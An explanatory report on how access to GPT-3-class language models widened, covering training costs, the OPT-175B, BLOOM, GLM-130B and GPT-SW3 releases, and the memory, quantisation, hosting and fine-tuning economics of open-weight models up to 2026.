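In 2022 Cottier predicted that about 20 more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. He reasoned that DeepMind's recipe had cut the cost by a factor of three and that, because wealth is very unequal, about ten times as many developers would be able to afford it. This implied 100 newcomers, which he lowered to 20 because many would lack the skills. With the corrected formula, the cost falls by a factor of only 1.6, so his estimate before the reduction for skills should have been below 100.

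The number of models grew quickly. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP by October 2024 and another 94 that probably did. There were fewer developers than models, because many models came from the same companies. Meta alone had released a dozen by that spring. The count includes image and video generators and sparse networks, which Cottier's definition excludes.

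An estimate of one hundred newcomers seems too high, since almost every new model with known compute would have had to come from a different developer. Twenty is plausible but may be too low. Rahman and colleagues found models from five countries that had none in Cottier's survey: the United Arab Emirates, Russia, Germany, Japan and Finland. China also had new developers, including the startups DeepSeek and Baichuan.

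### Prices since then

By 2022 the company Mosaic was advertising GPT-3's performance for about $460,000, a tenth of the original $4.6 million, according to Pilz and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues put the price of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. The computation per dollar of machine learning chips has historically doubled every two years. If that trend continued and rental prices followed it, Mosaic's price would have fallen to about $115,000 by late 2026, and the corrected version of Cottier's cloud estimate to about $440,000. A developer can therefore probably train a model with GPT-3's performance today for between $100,000 and $500,000. This covers only the final training run, and developers who own their chips would pay less.

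Meanwhile, the cost of training a leading model has risen. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had counted more than 30 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the scale of GPT-4. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, over 300 times GPT-3's compute.

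The price of a leading training run in 2026 is much less certain, because developers publish little about their best models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that spending on hardware for the largest run was growing about threefold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $100 million would become about $2.7 billion after three years. Pilz and colleagues cite slower growth, with spending doubling every two years, which would give about $280 million. In May 2025, companies were already building chip clusters worth around $10 billion each, but they use each cluster for more than one model, so this is not the price of a single run.

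Few organisations can compete at that level. When Epoch AI searched for the largest models, it looked most closely at seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Falling costs often do not let smaller developers catch up, and Pilz and colleagues explain why. In their model, a developer who invests i dollars gets f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of chips. Those operations yield a performance of f_a(f_h(i)), where f_a depends on the quality of the training methods. Better chips and better methods both raise the performance that a given sum can buy.

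As a result, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. DeepMind's recipe had both effects. It lowered the cost of matching GPT-3, so a volunteer group could come closer to it, and it also helped the richest laboratories move further beyond GPT-3, since DeepMind could improve on Gopher without using more compute.

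In practice the leaders gain even more than this model implies, because it assumes that everyone keeps spending the same amount and learns of every improvement. Leading companies have raised their spending fastest, and some also design their own chips. The leaders have also become less willing to publish their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019, but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

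Smaller developers can catch up where better performance stops being useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them now brings almost no improvement. Some uses of language models may be similar. A filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a better model. But where people compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, even a small lead may be worth paying for.

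Volunteers have also looked for ways to do without a sponsor. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that let chips in different places train one model while exchanging up to 500 times less data. By mid-2025 the startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had used such methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on different continents, using chips linked by ordinary internet connections. These models performed worse than others of the same size, and the methods do not reduce the computation needed. Large companies can use the same methods to combine their own data centres, and Kryś and colleagues expect these companies to keep their lead.

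## How did OPT-175B and BLOOM open the weights to others?

A researcher who could not pay for a training run could still study a model like GPT-3 if a developer shared the weights. In May 2022, Meta began giving the weights of OPT-175B to researchers it approved, and in July BigScience put BLOOM's weights online for anyone to download.

### How Meta trained OPT-175B

Zhang and colleagues aimed to roughly match GPT-3's sizes and performance so that people outside a few rich laboratories could study how such models work. They trained nine versions, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The training text was nearly all English and came to about 180 billion tokens, so a training run of 300 billion tokens repeated some of it.

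Meta used 992 A100 chips to train the largest version. According to *OPT-175B*, a set of technical notes on the project, the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and the on-call engineers kept a 114-page logbook during it. Meta published the logbook, although developers usually leave such details out of their papers.

In two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 servers. Each time, they paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and continued from the last saved copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted itself at least 70 more times. At the speed they report, the arithmetic would have taken about 33 days without interruptions. *OPT-175B* therefore puts the share of time in which the chips did useful work at 52% to 59%, depending on whether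 the run took 63 days or 56. Meta's researchers have given both figures.

When the loss shot up, the engineers also had to choose which saved copy of the model to restart from. They looked for one after which the activations in the last layer shrank instead of growing without limit. At one point they switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describe how the team had already abandoned a first full-scale attempt after its measurements went wrong. According to the notes, the engineers recorded the reason for each change along with its result, which makes the logbook more useful to another builder than a list of settings.

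### How close it came to GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks and left two out of the averages because each seemed to favour one of the models. Cottier calculated the average gap of about two points from the remaining 14. When the prompt contained no examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse mainly on a few others. Some tests were very small, including one with only 56 questions. The researchers also couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published score on one task through OpenAI's API, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams ran the tests.

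OPT-175B had a weakness that the averages do not reflect but users would notice quickly. When given an instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also got stuck repeating itself. OpenAI had by then described InstructGPT, a way of fine-tuning models to follow instructions, but Meta's researchers did no such fine-tuning because their main goal was to replicate the original GPT-3. These problems probably explain why people who tried the model found it worse than a two-point gap suggests.

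OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce abusive text and was better at recognising racist and sexist statements. Zhang and colleagues suspected that both results came from the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training data. They considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

### Who got the weights of OPT-175B

Anyone could download the smaller versions of OPT-175B. Meta AI announced seven of them, with up to 30 billion parameters, in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), and said one with 66 billion would follow soon. People had to apply for the full model. Meta invited applications from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research.

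Twelve weeks later, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an institutional email address and described their plans in detail, and staff then checked each request by hand. This screening was a sensible way to keep out people with no research purpose, but it favoured established researchers over students and newcomers.

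Some established researchers waited too. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing applied for OPT-175B's weights while building its own large model. In *GLM-130B*, the paper on that model, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that their applications had gone unapproved "for months". They had to copy OPT-175B's scores from Meta's paper, whereas they could download BLOOM and test it themselves. It is unclear whether Meta was wary of a competitor or simply slow.

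Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people could qualify for OPT-175B and receive it within a year, with a 90% range of 200 to 3,000. He based this on the number of language researchers at top universities and on how many applications Meta could process. The estimate of 1,000 seems too low given Meta's figures. At the rate of the first twelve weeks, Meta would have approved about 2,900 entities in a year, and a single university could have several researchers using the model. But the pace may have slowed once Meta had dealt with the strongest applicants.

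Meta could choose who received the weights, but it had less control over how they were used afterwards. By October 2022, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, was running a public API for OPT-175B. People who would not have passed Meta's checks could send prompts to the model, though they couldn't inspect or alter it.

### BLOOM, a public project

BLOOM began with the French grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, and French researchers working on language started the BigScience project around this grant and then opened it to others (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, including linguists, lawyers and philosophers, and hundreds contributed directly to the model, the data or the tools. The participants divided the work among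 30 groups.

The volunteers wanted a model for people who don't work in English. They built a dataset called ROOTS, with 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They started with eight of the world's largest languages and invited fluent speakers to help. Any group of three or more participants could then add another language if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. Fluent speakers also set the filters that separated ordinary writing from spam and computer errors, because rules made for English often discard good text in other languages.

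The amount of text in ROOTS still varies widely by language. English makes up about 30%, Chinese 16% and French 13%, while Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has 170 kilobytes, less text than a short novel. BLOOM scored 37.4 on a translation test from Swahili into English, well above the 30.4 of a smaller system built for translation. From Yoruba into English it scored 4.1, low enough to make the translations nearly useless, though the specialised system did no better.

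Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 A100 chips and went more smoothly than Meta's training of OPT-175B. One or two chips failed each week, but spare servers took over automatically, and the software saved a copy of the model every three hours. The loss shot up only once, and the model recovered quickly. After worse trouble in a trial with 104 billion parameters, the engineers had switched to a number format with a wider range, which the newer chips supported. Le Scao and colleagues credit this format with solving the problem. Meta had kept OPT-175B's weights in the older format.

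### Why BLOOM is not a copy of GPT-3

BigScience considered copying an existing design for BLOOM but decided instead to test possible improvements on smaller models, though BLOOM ended up close to GPT-3 in size. It has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3.

BigScience made two changes to the network. GPT-3 learns a separate marker for each position in the text, whereas BLOOM gives less weight to a token the further away it is, which made training smoother and the results better. BigScience also added a step that rescales values right after the network's first layer. This kept training stable, but in earlier experiments it had made models worse at tasks given without examples, so the volunteers accepted somewhat worse performance to lower the risk of failure. They also gave BLOOM a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, five times that of GPT-3, so that it would not split words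 in other languages into tiny pieces. BLOOM's training data differed even more from GPT-3's, in which 93% of the words were English.

Cottier guessed that BLOOM was about two points worse than GPT-3 on average, with a range of 1 to 10, because it had scored about the same as OPT-175B on the few tasks BigScience had tested both on. That guess seems too generous to BLOOM in English. When Zeng and colleagues tested BLOOM on the MMLU exams, it got about 32%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and 25% for random guessing. Their own model was a rival to BLOOM, but BLOOM's weights were public, so anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test.

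BLOOM is therefore a case of incremental research that its developers then published.

### A download with conditions

Users of BLOOM didn't have to apply for access. They could download the weights from Hugging Face's website or type a prompt into a box there. The weights came under a new Responsible AI License, which let people use the model free of charge but prohibited 13 kinds of use. The restrictions also covered models that others made from BLOOM by fine-tuning or distillation. BigScience released the code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without such restrictions.

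The licence gave BigScience legal grounds to object to misuse but no way to detect it, because running BLOOM on a private server leaves no record with its developers. The restrictions probably deterred companies with lawyers more than people who already intended to break the law.

Anyone could download BLOOM without waiting for approval, and Hugging Face reported about 15,000 downloads in the month before 10 October 2022. That is more than Meta's 668 approvals, but the two figures are hard to compare because one person can download a model many times.

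BigScience could share only 223 of the 498 parts of its training data, ROOTS, because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the people who had supplied the text. Researchers who needed the rest could sign up to join a project analysing it. A fully open model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the training code and all the data. BLOOM came close, but an outsider could not have retrained it from the public files alone.

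### GLM-130B and GPT-SW3

Two later projects show that developers could also change their minds about access, or mean different things by "open".

Researchers at Tsinghua conceived GLM-130B in December 2021, partly because most people couldn't use GPT-3. For months no organisation wanted to pay for such a large project and give the result away. In April 2022 the startup Zhipu lent them 96 servers with eight A100 chips each, and they trained the model in 60 days on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. By the usual formula, training took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as GPT-3. Unlike GPT-3, the model learned to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. It scored 44.8% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-3, and 80.2% on LAMBADA without examples, compared with GPT-3's 76.2%.

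Zeng and colleagues wanted a model that "anyone, anywhere can download", and described its weights as publicly accessible in their paper. But when the model came out in August 2022, people first had to fill in an application form. The team had itself waited for Meta's approval, which was apparently harder to get.

Sweden's GPT-SW3 models moved from restricted to open access by design. The national centre AI Sweden built them with the research institute RISE for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Icelandic. Even the largest, with 40 billion parameters, took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train, just below Cottier's threshold. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-SW3*, explain that they first gave the weights only to Nordic researchers whose applications they had checked by hand. After about six months without signs of serious flaws or harm, they released the models to everyone and allowed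 commercial use.

The six-month trial was long enough to find faults that honest users run into, but it could reveal little about deliberate misuse because the people most likely to attempt it had no access to the model. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the model worked than that releasing it openly was safe.

| Model | Weights | Code | Training data | Licence for the weights | Who could get the largest version |
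|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Nine sizes | Published, with the logbook | Mixture of existing public collections | Non-commercial research | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | Six sizes | Published | 223 of 498 parts available | Free use, with 13 prohibited kinds | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | One size | Published, with training logs | Existing collections and the team's own web crawl | Non-commercial research | Applicants at first |
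| GPT-SW3 | Six sizes | Built on NVIDIA's software | New collection, described in a separate paper | BigScience's licence, then Apache 2.0, both modified | Vetted Nordic researchers, then anyone |

### What researchers did with the weights

Meta's list of early requests for OPT-175B includes plans for protein design, translation for languages with little text, moderation of online platforms and proofs in mathematical logic. Many of these plans needed only the model's answers, which an API could have supplied.

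Work on compressing models did need the weights. To fit a model into less memory, engineers store its numbers less precisely, but a few activations are so much larger than the rest that ordinary rounding ruins the calculation. Tim Dettmers and colleagues examined OPT-175B and BLOOM and found that these outliers appeared in about 0.1% of the dimensions the models use to represent text. Their software kept those dimensions at higher precision and rounded everything else to eight bits.

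Zeng and colleagues found that about 30% of the dimensions in GLM-130B had outliers, so the same method would have saved much less. They left the activations alone and rounded only the weights, to four bits each, with almost no loss of accuracy. They then examined BLOOM's weights to see why the same rounding made that model less accurate, and found that the values in two parts of each layer were spread too widely. OpenAI's customers could not have done any of this with GPT-3. The difference between the models also shows that a finding about one open model may not hold for another, let alone for a closed one.

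BigScience's own members fine-tuned BLOOM on 83 datasets whose tasks they had phrased as instructions. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, followed requests in many languages better than BLOOM did. Difficulty following requests was one of the main weaknesses of both BLOOM and OPT-175B.

Developers building their own models learned more from the documentation than from the weights. Zeng and colleagues compared their training failures with those at Meta and BigScience and looked for a fix that reduced performance less than BigScience's extra rescaling step did. The Swedish team borrowed text-filtering rules from ROOTS and adapted BigScience's licence. But GLM-130B's training began three days after Meta announced OPT-175B, so Meta's logbook can hardly have shaped its design.

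### Many more users, but of weaker models

Cottier concluded that incremental research was the main way to gain direct access to a GPT-3-like model until May 2022, and that open publication was the main way after that. He based this on how many people each route reached. A developer that built a model gave access mainly to its own staff, whereas publishing OPT-175B could give about 1,000 people access to the same kind of model, and BLOOM had no upper limit. His argument is convincing for access to weights, but it does not mean that 1,000 more people could have trained such a model.

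The Russian company Yandex may have released the weights of a GPT-3-like model to everyone before BigScience did. It had already put the 100-billion-parameter YaLM online, but Cottier guessed that YaLM was not comparable to GPT-3. He was 80% confident that no other GPT-3-like model was widely available for download before July 2022.

OPT-175B and BLOOM were behind the best closed models from the start. OPT-175B came out two years after GPT-3 and did not quite match it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that Google's PaLM, which had appeared a month earlier, generally did better, even when they compared versions of similar size. DeepMind's Chinchilla had scored more than twice as high as BLOOM on MMLU with fewer than half the parameters. Researchers studying either release could therefore learn only part of what the most capable models could do or how they might go wrong.

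Other open models soon outperformed OPT-175B and BLOOM. Within three months of Meta's announcement, GLM-130B beat BLOOM by 12.7 points on MMLU and OPT-175B by 6.5 points on LAMBADA. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a stronger family of models with at most 65 billion parameters. Ekgren and colleagues list 30 language models with more than 20 billion parameters and mark 15 as open, all from 2022 or later. The 15 include OPT-175B, although its users needed Meta's permission.

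## Who can run and adapt a model once its weights are public?

From July 2022, anyone could download BLOOM, but an ordinary computer could not run it. What people could do with it depended mostly on whether they could buy or rent enough memory and how much they knew about running large models.

### How much memory a model needs

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The computer uses nearly all of them to generate each token, so it runs the model quickly only if they all fit in the fast memory attached to its chips. An A100, the usual chip in 2022, had at most 80 gigabytes of this memory. Five could hold the weights, but A100s usually came in servers of eight, with 640 gigabytes in total.

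The spare 290 gigabytes or so can hold the intermediate results that the model keeps for every earlier token in a text. BLOOM keeps two lists of 14,336 numbers for each token in each of its 70 layers, or about four megabytes per token. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore needs about 8 gigabytes, and the server has room for at most 35 such texts at once. Processing many texts together takes much less time than processing them in turn, because the chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory, and a single reading can serve every text in the batch.

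### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. To limit the rounding error, the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7. The software can store a scale of 0.1 for the group and a whole number from −7 to 7 for each weight. It stores a weight of 0.23 as 2, then multiplies by the scale to get 0.2 when the model runs. If 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, the scales add only a quarter of a bit per weight.

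The table shows the memory for the weights alone, leaving out the scales and the intermediate results.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB | 1 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 352 GB | 176 GB | 88 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Rounding also costs some accuracy, and BLOOM lost more of it at four bits than GLM-130B did.

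### Running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, is about 16 times the size of BLOOM. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters, and its weights have been on Hugging Face since early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

K3 is a sparse network that sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter in use, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations and BLOOM about 352 billion. But all of K3's experts have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

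Moonshot published the weights of the experts in a four-bit format. Even so, the model barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a free program for running language models. Outsiders have already adapted the format to other hardware. vessl's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* offers a version for the H200, an even older chip. This version doesn't fit on a server with eight H200s either, but on 16 it generated 328 tokens a second in a test, compared with 278 for Moonshot's format.

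People with less hardware can run a smaller model, but the results are weaker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best open-weight models for different kinds of hardware, using an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. The best model that could run on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that could run on a single chip scored 23 points below.

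### What it cost to run BLOOM in 2022

Cottier compared the cost of running BLOOM with that of using GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. A server with eight A100s rented for $10 an hour, or $240 a day. He estimated that BLOOM could generate 200 million tokens a day on it, or about 150 million English words. OpenAI charged $0.02 for 1,000 tokens, so the same amount of text from GPT-3 would have cost $4,000.

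The rented server was nearly 17 times cheaper, but only for someone who kept it busy all day. A day's rent of $240 would buy about 9 million words from OpenAI, so anyone who needed fewer words a day would have paid less by using the API. The price of $10 an hour also required a commitment of at least three months, or about $21,600. BLOOM's English was probably worse than GPT-3's, so some users would have needed more attempts to get a usable text.

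Cottier thought only tens to hundreds of individuals could afford to run BLOOM for a year, at about $90,000. A commenter replied that many software engineers earn $190,000 to $300,000 after tax. More people could probably have afforded it than Cottier thought, though few would have had a reason to do it. For a company or a university department, the sum was small compared with the millions it cost to train such a model.

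### How many people had the skills?

Cottier estimated that 5,000 people in the world could run BLOOM on a server they had rented or bought, with a 90% range of 100 to 45,000. He assumed that it would take an excellent computer science graduate with some training in language models, working full-time for up to three months. The United States has about two million computer science graduates in work. He scaled this up to the world's population, then took 1% of the result for the best graduates and 1% of those for the ones who knew enough about machine learning:

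2 million × (8 billion / 335 million) × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 4,800

To estimate the low end of the range, he started with the 73 engineers he had counted on the core teams of such models. The high end is the number of BLOOM downloads over three months, at 15,000 a month.

A commenter who had run Galactica, a Meta model with 120 billion parameters, called Cottier's estimate a serious underestimate. The commenter said that running the model took about five hours and $10, using Hugging Face software that also runs BLOOM. One person's experience doesn't show how long a beginner would take, but skill alone can't easily explain a gap between five hours and three months. Cottier also assumes that computer science degrees are as common everywhere as in the United States, which makes his estimate too high. But his requirement that people be in the top 1% twice over probably lowers it by more, so the true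 number was likely well above 5,000.

Far fewer people actually ran a model themselves than were able to. Cottier guessed that only 10 to 1,000 people would learn to run BLOOM themselves and then use it for something, because the rest would find an API easier. The commenter also thought that far fewer people were interested than were able.

### Large deployments

One server is enough for a research project but not for a popular product. Cottier estimated that generating as much text as 1% of all posts on Twitter would take about $160,000 of computing a year with BLOOM, compared with $1.9 million through OpenAI's API. He put the cost of helping a million programmers with a model of GPT-3's size at about $2 million a year, with a range of $260,000 to $8.4 million. He concluded that even the largest worthwhile deployment would cost about 20% as much as developing the model, with a range of 10%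 to 68%.

In February 2023 he withdrew this conclusion for the most successful models, writing that companies use much more compute to run them than to develop them. He had since seen figures from Facebook and Google. Running models took about 70% of the power capacity of Facebook's AI systems and about 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning. Both figures cover all machine learning at these companies, including systems that recommend posts or rank search results, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. But the correction seems right, because a model is trained once and a popular one may answer questions from millions of people every day.

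Cottier still considered training the greater obstacle because its cost comes all at once, while a company that runs a model can start with one server and add more as its income grows.

### Companies that host open-weight models

Most people who use a large open-weight model never download it. A hosting company loads the weights onto its own servers and sells access through an API, much as OpenAI does with its own models. The company combines requests from many customers, so its chips are rarely idle and each customer pays for only a small part of a server. Someone who needs a thousand words a day can use a model that takes 16 expensive chips to run.

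Customers of a host give up some of the advantages of having the weights, since their prompts pass through another company's machines. They still depend less on a single company than OpenAI's customers do, because several hosts can offer the same model. If one raises its prices or withdraws the model, customers can move to another or run the weights themselves. However, Michaelov and colleagues point out that quantisation, hardware and software versions can all affect a model's behaviour, so different hosts may give different answers.

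Hosting has become a large business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison somewhat overstates Fireworks's relative size, because OpenAI's API traffic had several more months to grow and the API figure excludes ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chat service.

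Moonshot also sells access to its own models. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, generating Cottier's 150 million words would cost about $2,000, half the price of GPT-3 in 2022, for a far more capable model. Weaker models are much cheaper. A million input tokens and a million output tokens cost $12 in total from Moonshot, but $0.75 with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak times. At the DeepSeek price, the 150 million words would cost less than $150, which is less than Cottier expected to pay to use BLOOM for a day.

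### What developers use

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, which in most cases means open-weight ones, 71% used closed models, and half used both. Among developers who used open models, 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% among those who used closed models.

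SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that large companies put closed models into production much more often than small ones do (73% against 54%), but open models only slightly more often (57% against 53%). Large companies have more money and expertise, so SlashData argues that neither can explain this difference. It concludes that developers lack good tools for running and updating open models.

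This is only part of the explanation. The obstacle developers reported most often in Mozilla's survey was the cost of computing (27%), followed by worries about security, privacy or legal compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%). Only 17% said that the models were not good enough. Large companies may also prefer closed models because the seller takes on some of the legal and security work, and better tools would not change that. The survey counts developers, not how much they use each model, so someone who tried an open model once may count the same as someone who relies on it every day.

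OpenRouter lets customers reach many companies' models through one account. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models, measured in tokens, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That month an open-weight model also received the most requests for the first time, when DeepSeek overtook Google.

OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic that passes through it. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, because its customers are a limited group and favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. They also cite an earlier estimate that closed models had 80% of all use and 95% of the revenue. That estimate predates the strongest open-weight models,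 but it suggests that first place on OpenRouter may be a poor guide to the market as a whole.

### How outsiders fine-tune a large model

People with the weights can also change how a model behaves by fine-tuning it. Like any training, fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the model. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 2.8 terabytes for BLOOM. That much memory requires at least 36 A100s, compared with five for the weights alone.

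Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights. In GPT-3 a typical table W has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + B × A

B has 12,288 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 12,288 columns. Users often set r, called the rank, to a small value such as 8. The two tables together then have 2 × 12,288 × 8 = 196,608 numbers, 768 times fewer than W. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

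Only A and B need the extra memory for training. The software still has to load W, but it can keep W in four bits, so a single server can fine-tune BLOOM. The finished tables, called an adapter, fit in a small file that people can share without the rest of the model. They can also add B × A to W permanently, and the model then runs as fast as the original. However, a low rank limits how much the model can change. An adapter may be enough to teach a model a company's style of writing but may not be enough for a whole new language.

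Adapting the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes free software for training K3 further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The software was ready on the day Moonshot released the weights, but its users need enough chips to hold K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. People without that hardware can pay for a fine-tuning service such as Tinker, from the American startup Thinking Machines. Every model Tinker offers has open weights, according to Hugging Face (2026).

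### Families of derivative models

Many people publish the models they have adapted. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected information on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones came from which. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives, including models made from other derivatives. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own.

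Laufer and colleagues found that models derived from others often have more permissive licences than the originals, sometimes in breach of the original terms, and shorter descriptions. The more permissive licences are a problem for models like BLOOM, whose licence restrictions were supposed to cover every model derived from it. Derivatives also tend to support fewer languages, often only English.

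Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most popular starting point for adaptation. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026, or more than 200,000 including models that only list Qwen as a tag. Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

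Not all derivatives get much use. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, less than 0.2% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face's report attributes that 49.6% to the top 200 models, but this seems to be a mistake, since Longpre and colleagues took the top 200 for each of 265 weeks, a total of 2,875 different models.

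### Most downloads are of small models

Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion model downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting each user at most once a day for each model. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Kimi K3 is almost 7,000 times larger than a model of the 2025 median size, which takes up 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and can run on a phone.

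These figures cover models of all kinds, many of which sort images or search documents rather than write text. Mozilla reports that farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a network connection. Automatic downloads also distort the figures. Automated tests of the vLLM software download the smallest version of OPT-175B, with 125 million parameters, every time they run, although hardly anyone uses that model any more. Longpre and colleagues therefore ignored downloads of models more than a year old in much of their analysis.

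New intermediaries make larger models easier to run. They quantise a developer's weights or convert them for particular software, then publish the result. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. Quantised models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before. Some people who could not have run the original model can run one of these versions on a laptop, without needing to know how to quantise it.

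### What the weights leave out

A group with enough chips can do a lot with someone else's weights. Huxiu reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further in hundreds of fields, without repeating the long first stage in which K3 learned to predict text. Anyone with K3's weights could try something similar. But Moonshot plans to make its next leading model larger, which will require training new weights, probably from the beginning. To do the same, an outsider would need a comparable collection of text, the code to filter it, and a training program that works on thousands of chips, none of which can be recovered from the weights.

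Developers now publish less of their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data received 79% of downloads up to 2022, but about 39% in 2025. Some of the fall reflects a change in what people download, since the popular models of the earlier period were small and trained on well-known public text. But newer developers also have reasons to keep their data private. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with enough information about the data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

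Published papers fill part of the gap. Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's designs shows that an experienced company can learn a lot from a good description and a working model. The missing data and code are a bigger problem for a newcomer. People who have only fine-tuned a model have also had no practice at the hardest parts of building one, such as keeping a training run stable for weeks on thousands of chips.

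### Fully open models, and who needs them

A few developers have also released their training data, training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Michaelov and colleagues name three of these models, Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, as the most open available. Pythia comes from EleutherAI, SmolLM from Hugging Face, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle.

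How much openness a researcher needs depends on the question. According to Michaelov and colleagues, open weights are enough to test what a model does and compare it with others, partly because they let researchers see the probability of every possible next word. In their example, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something else. A researcher can test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water" as the filling, even if neither is its first choice.

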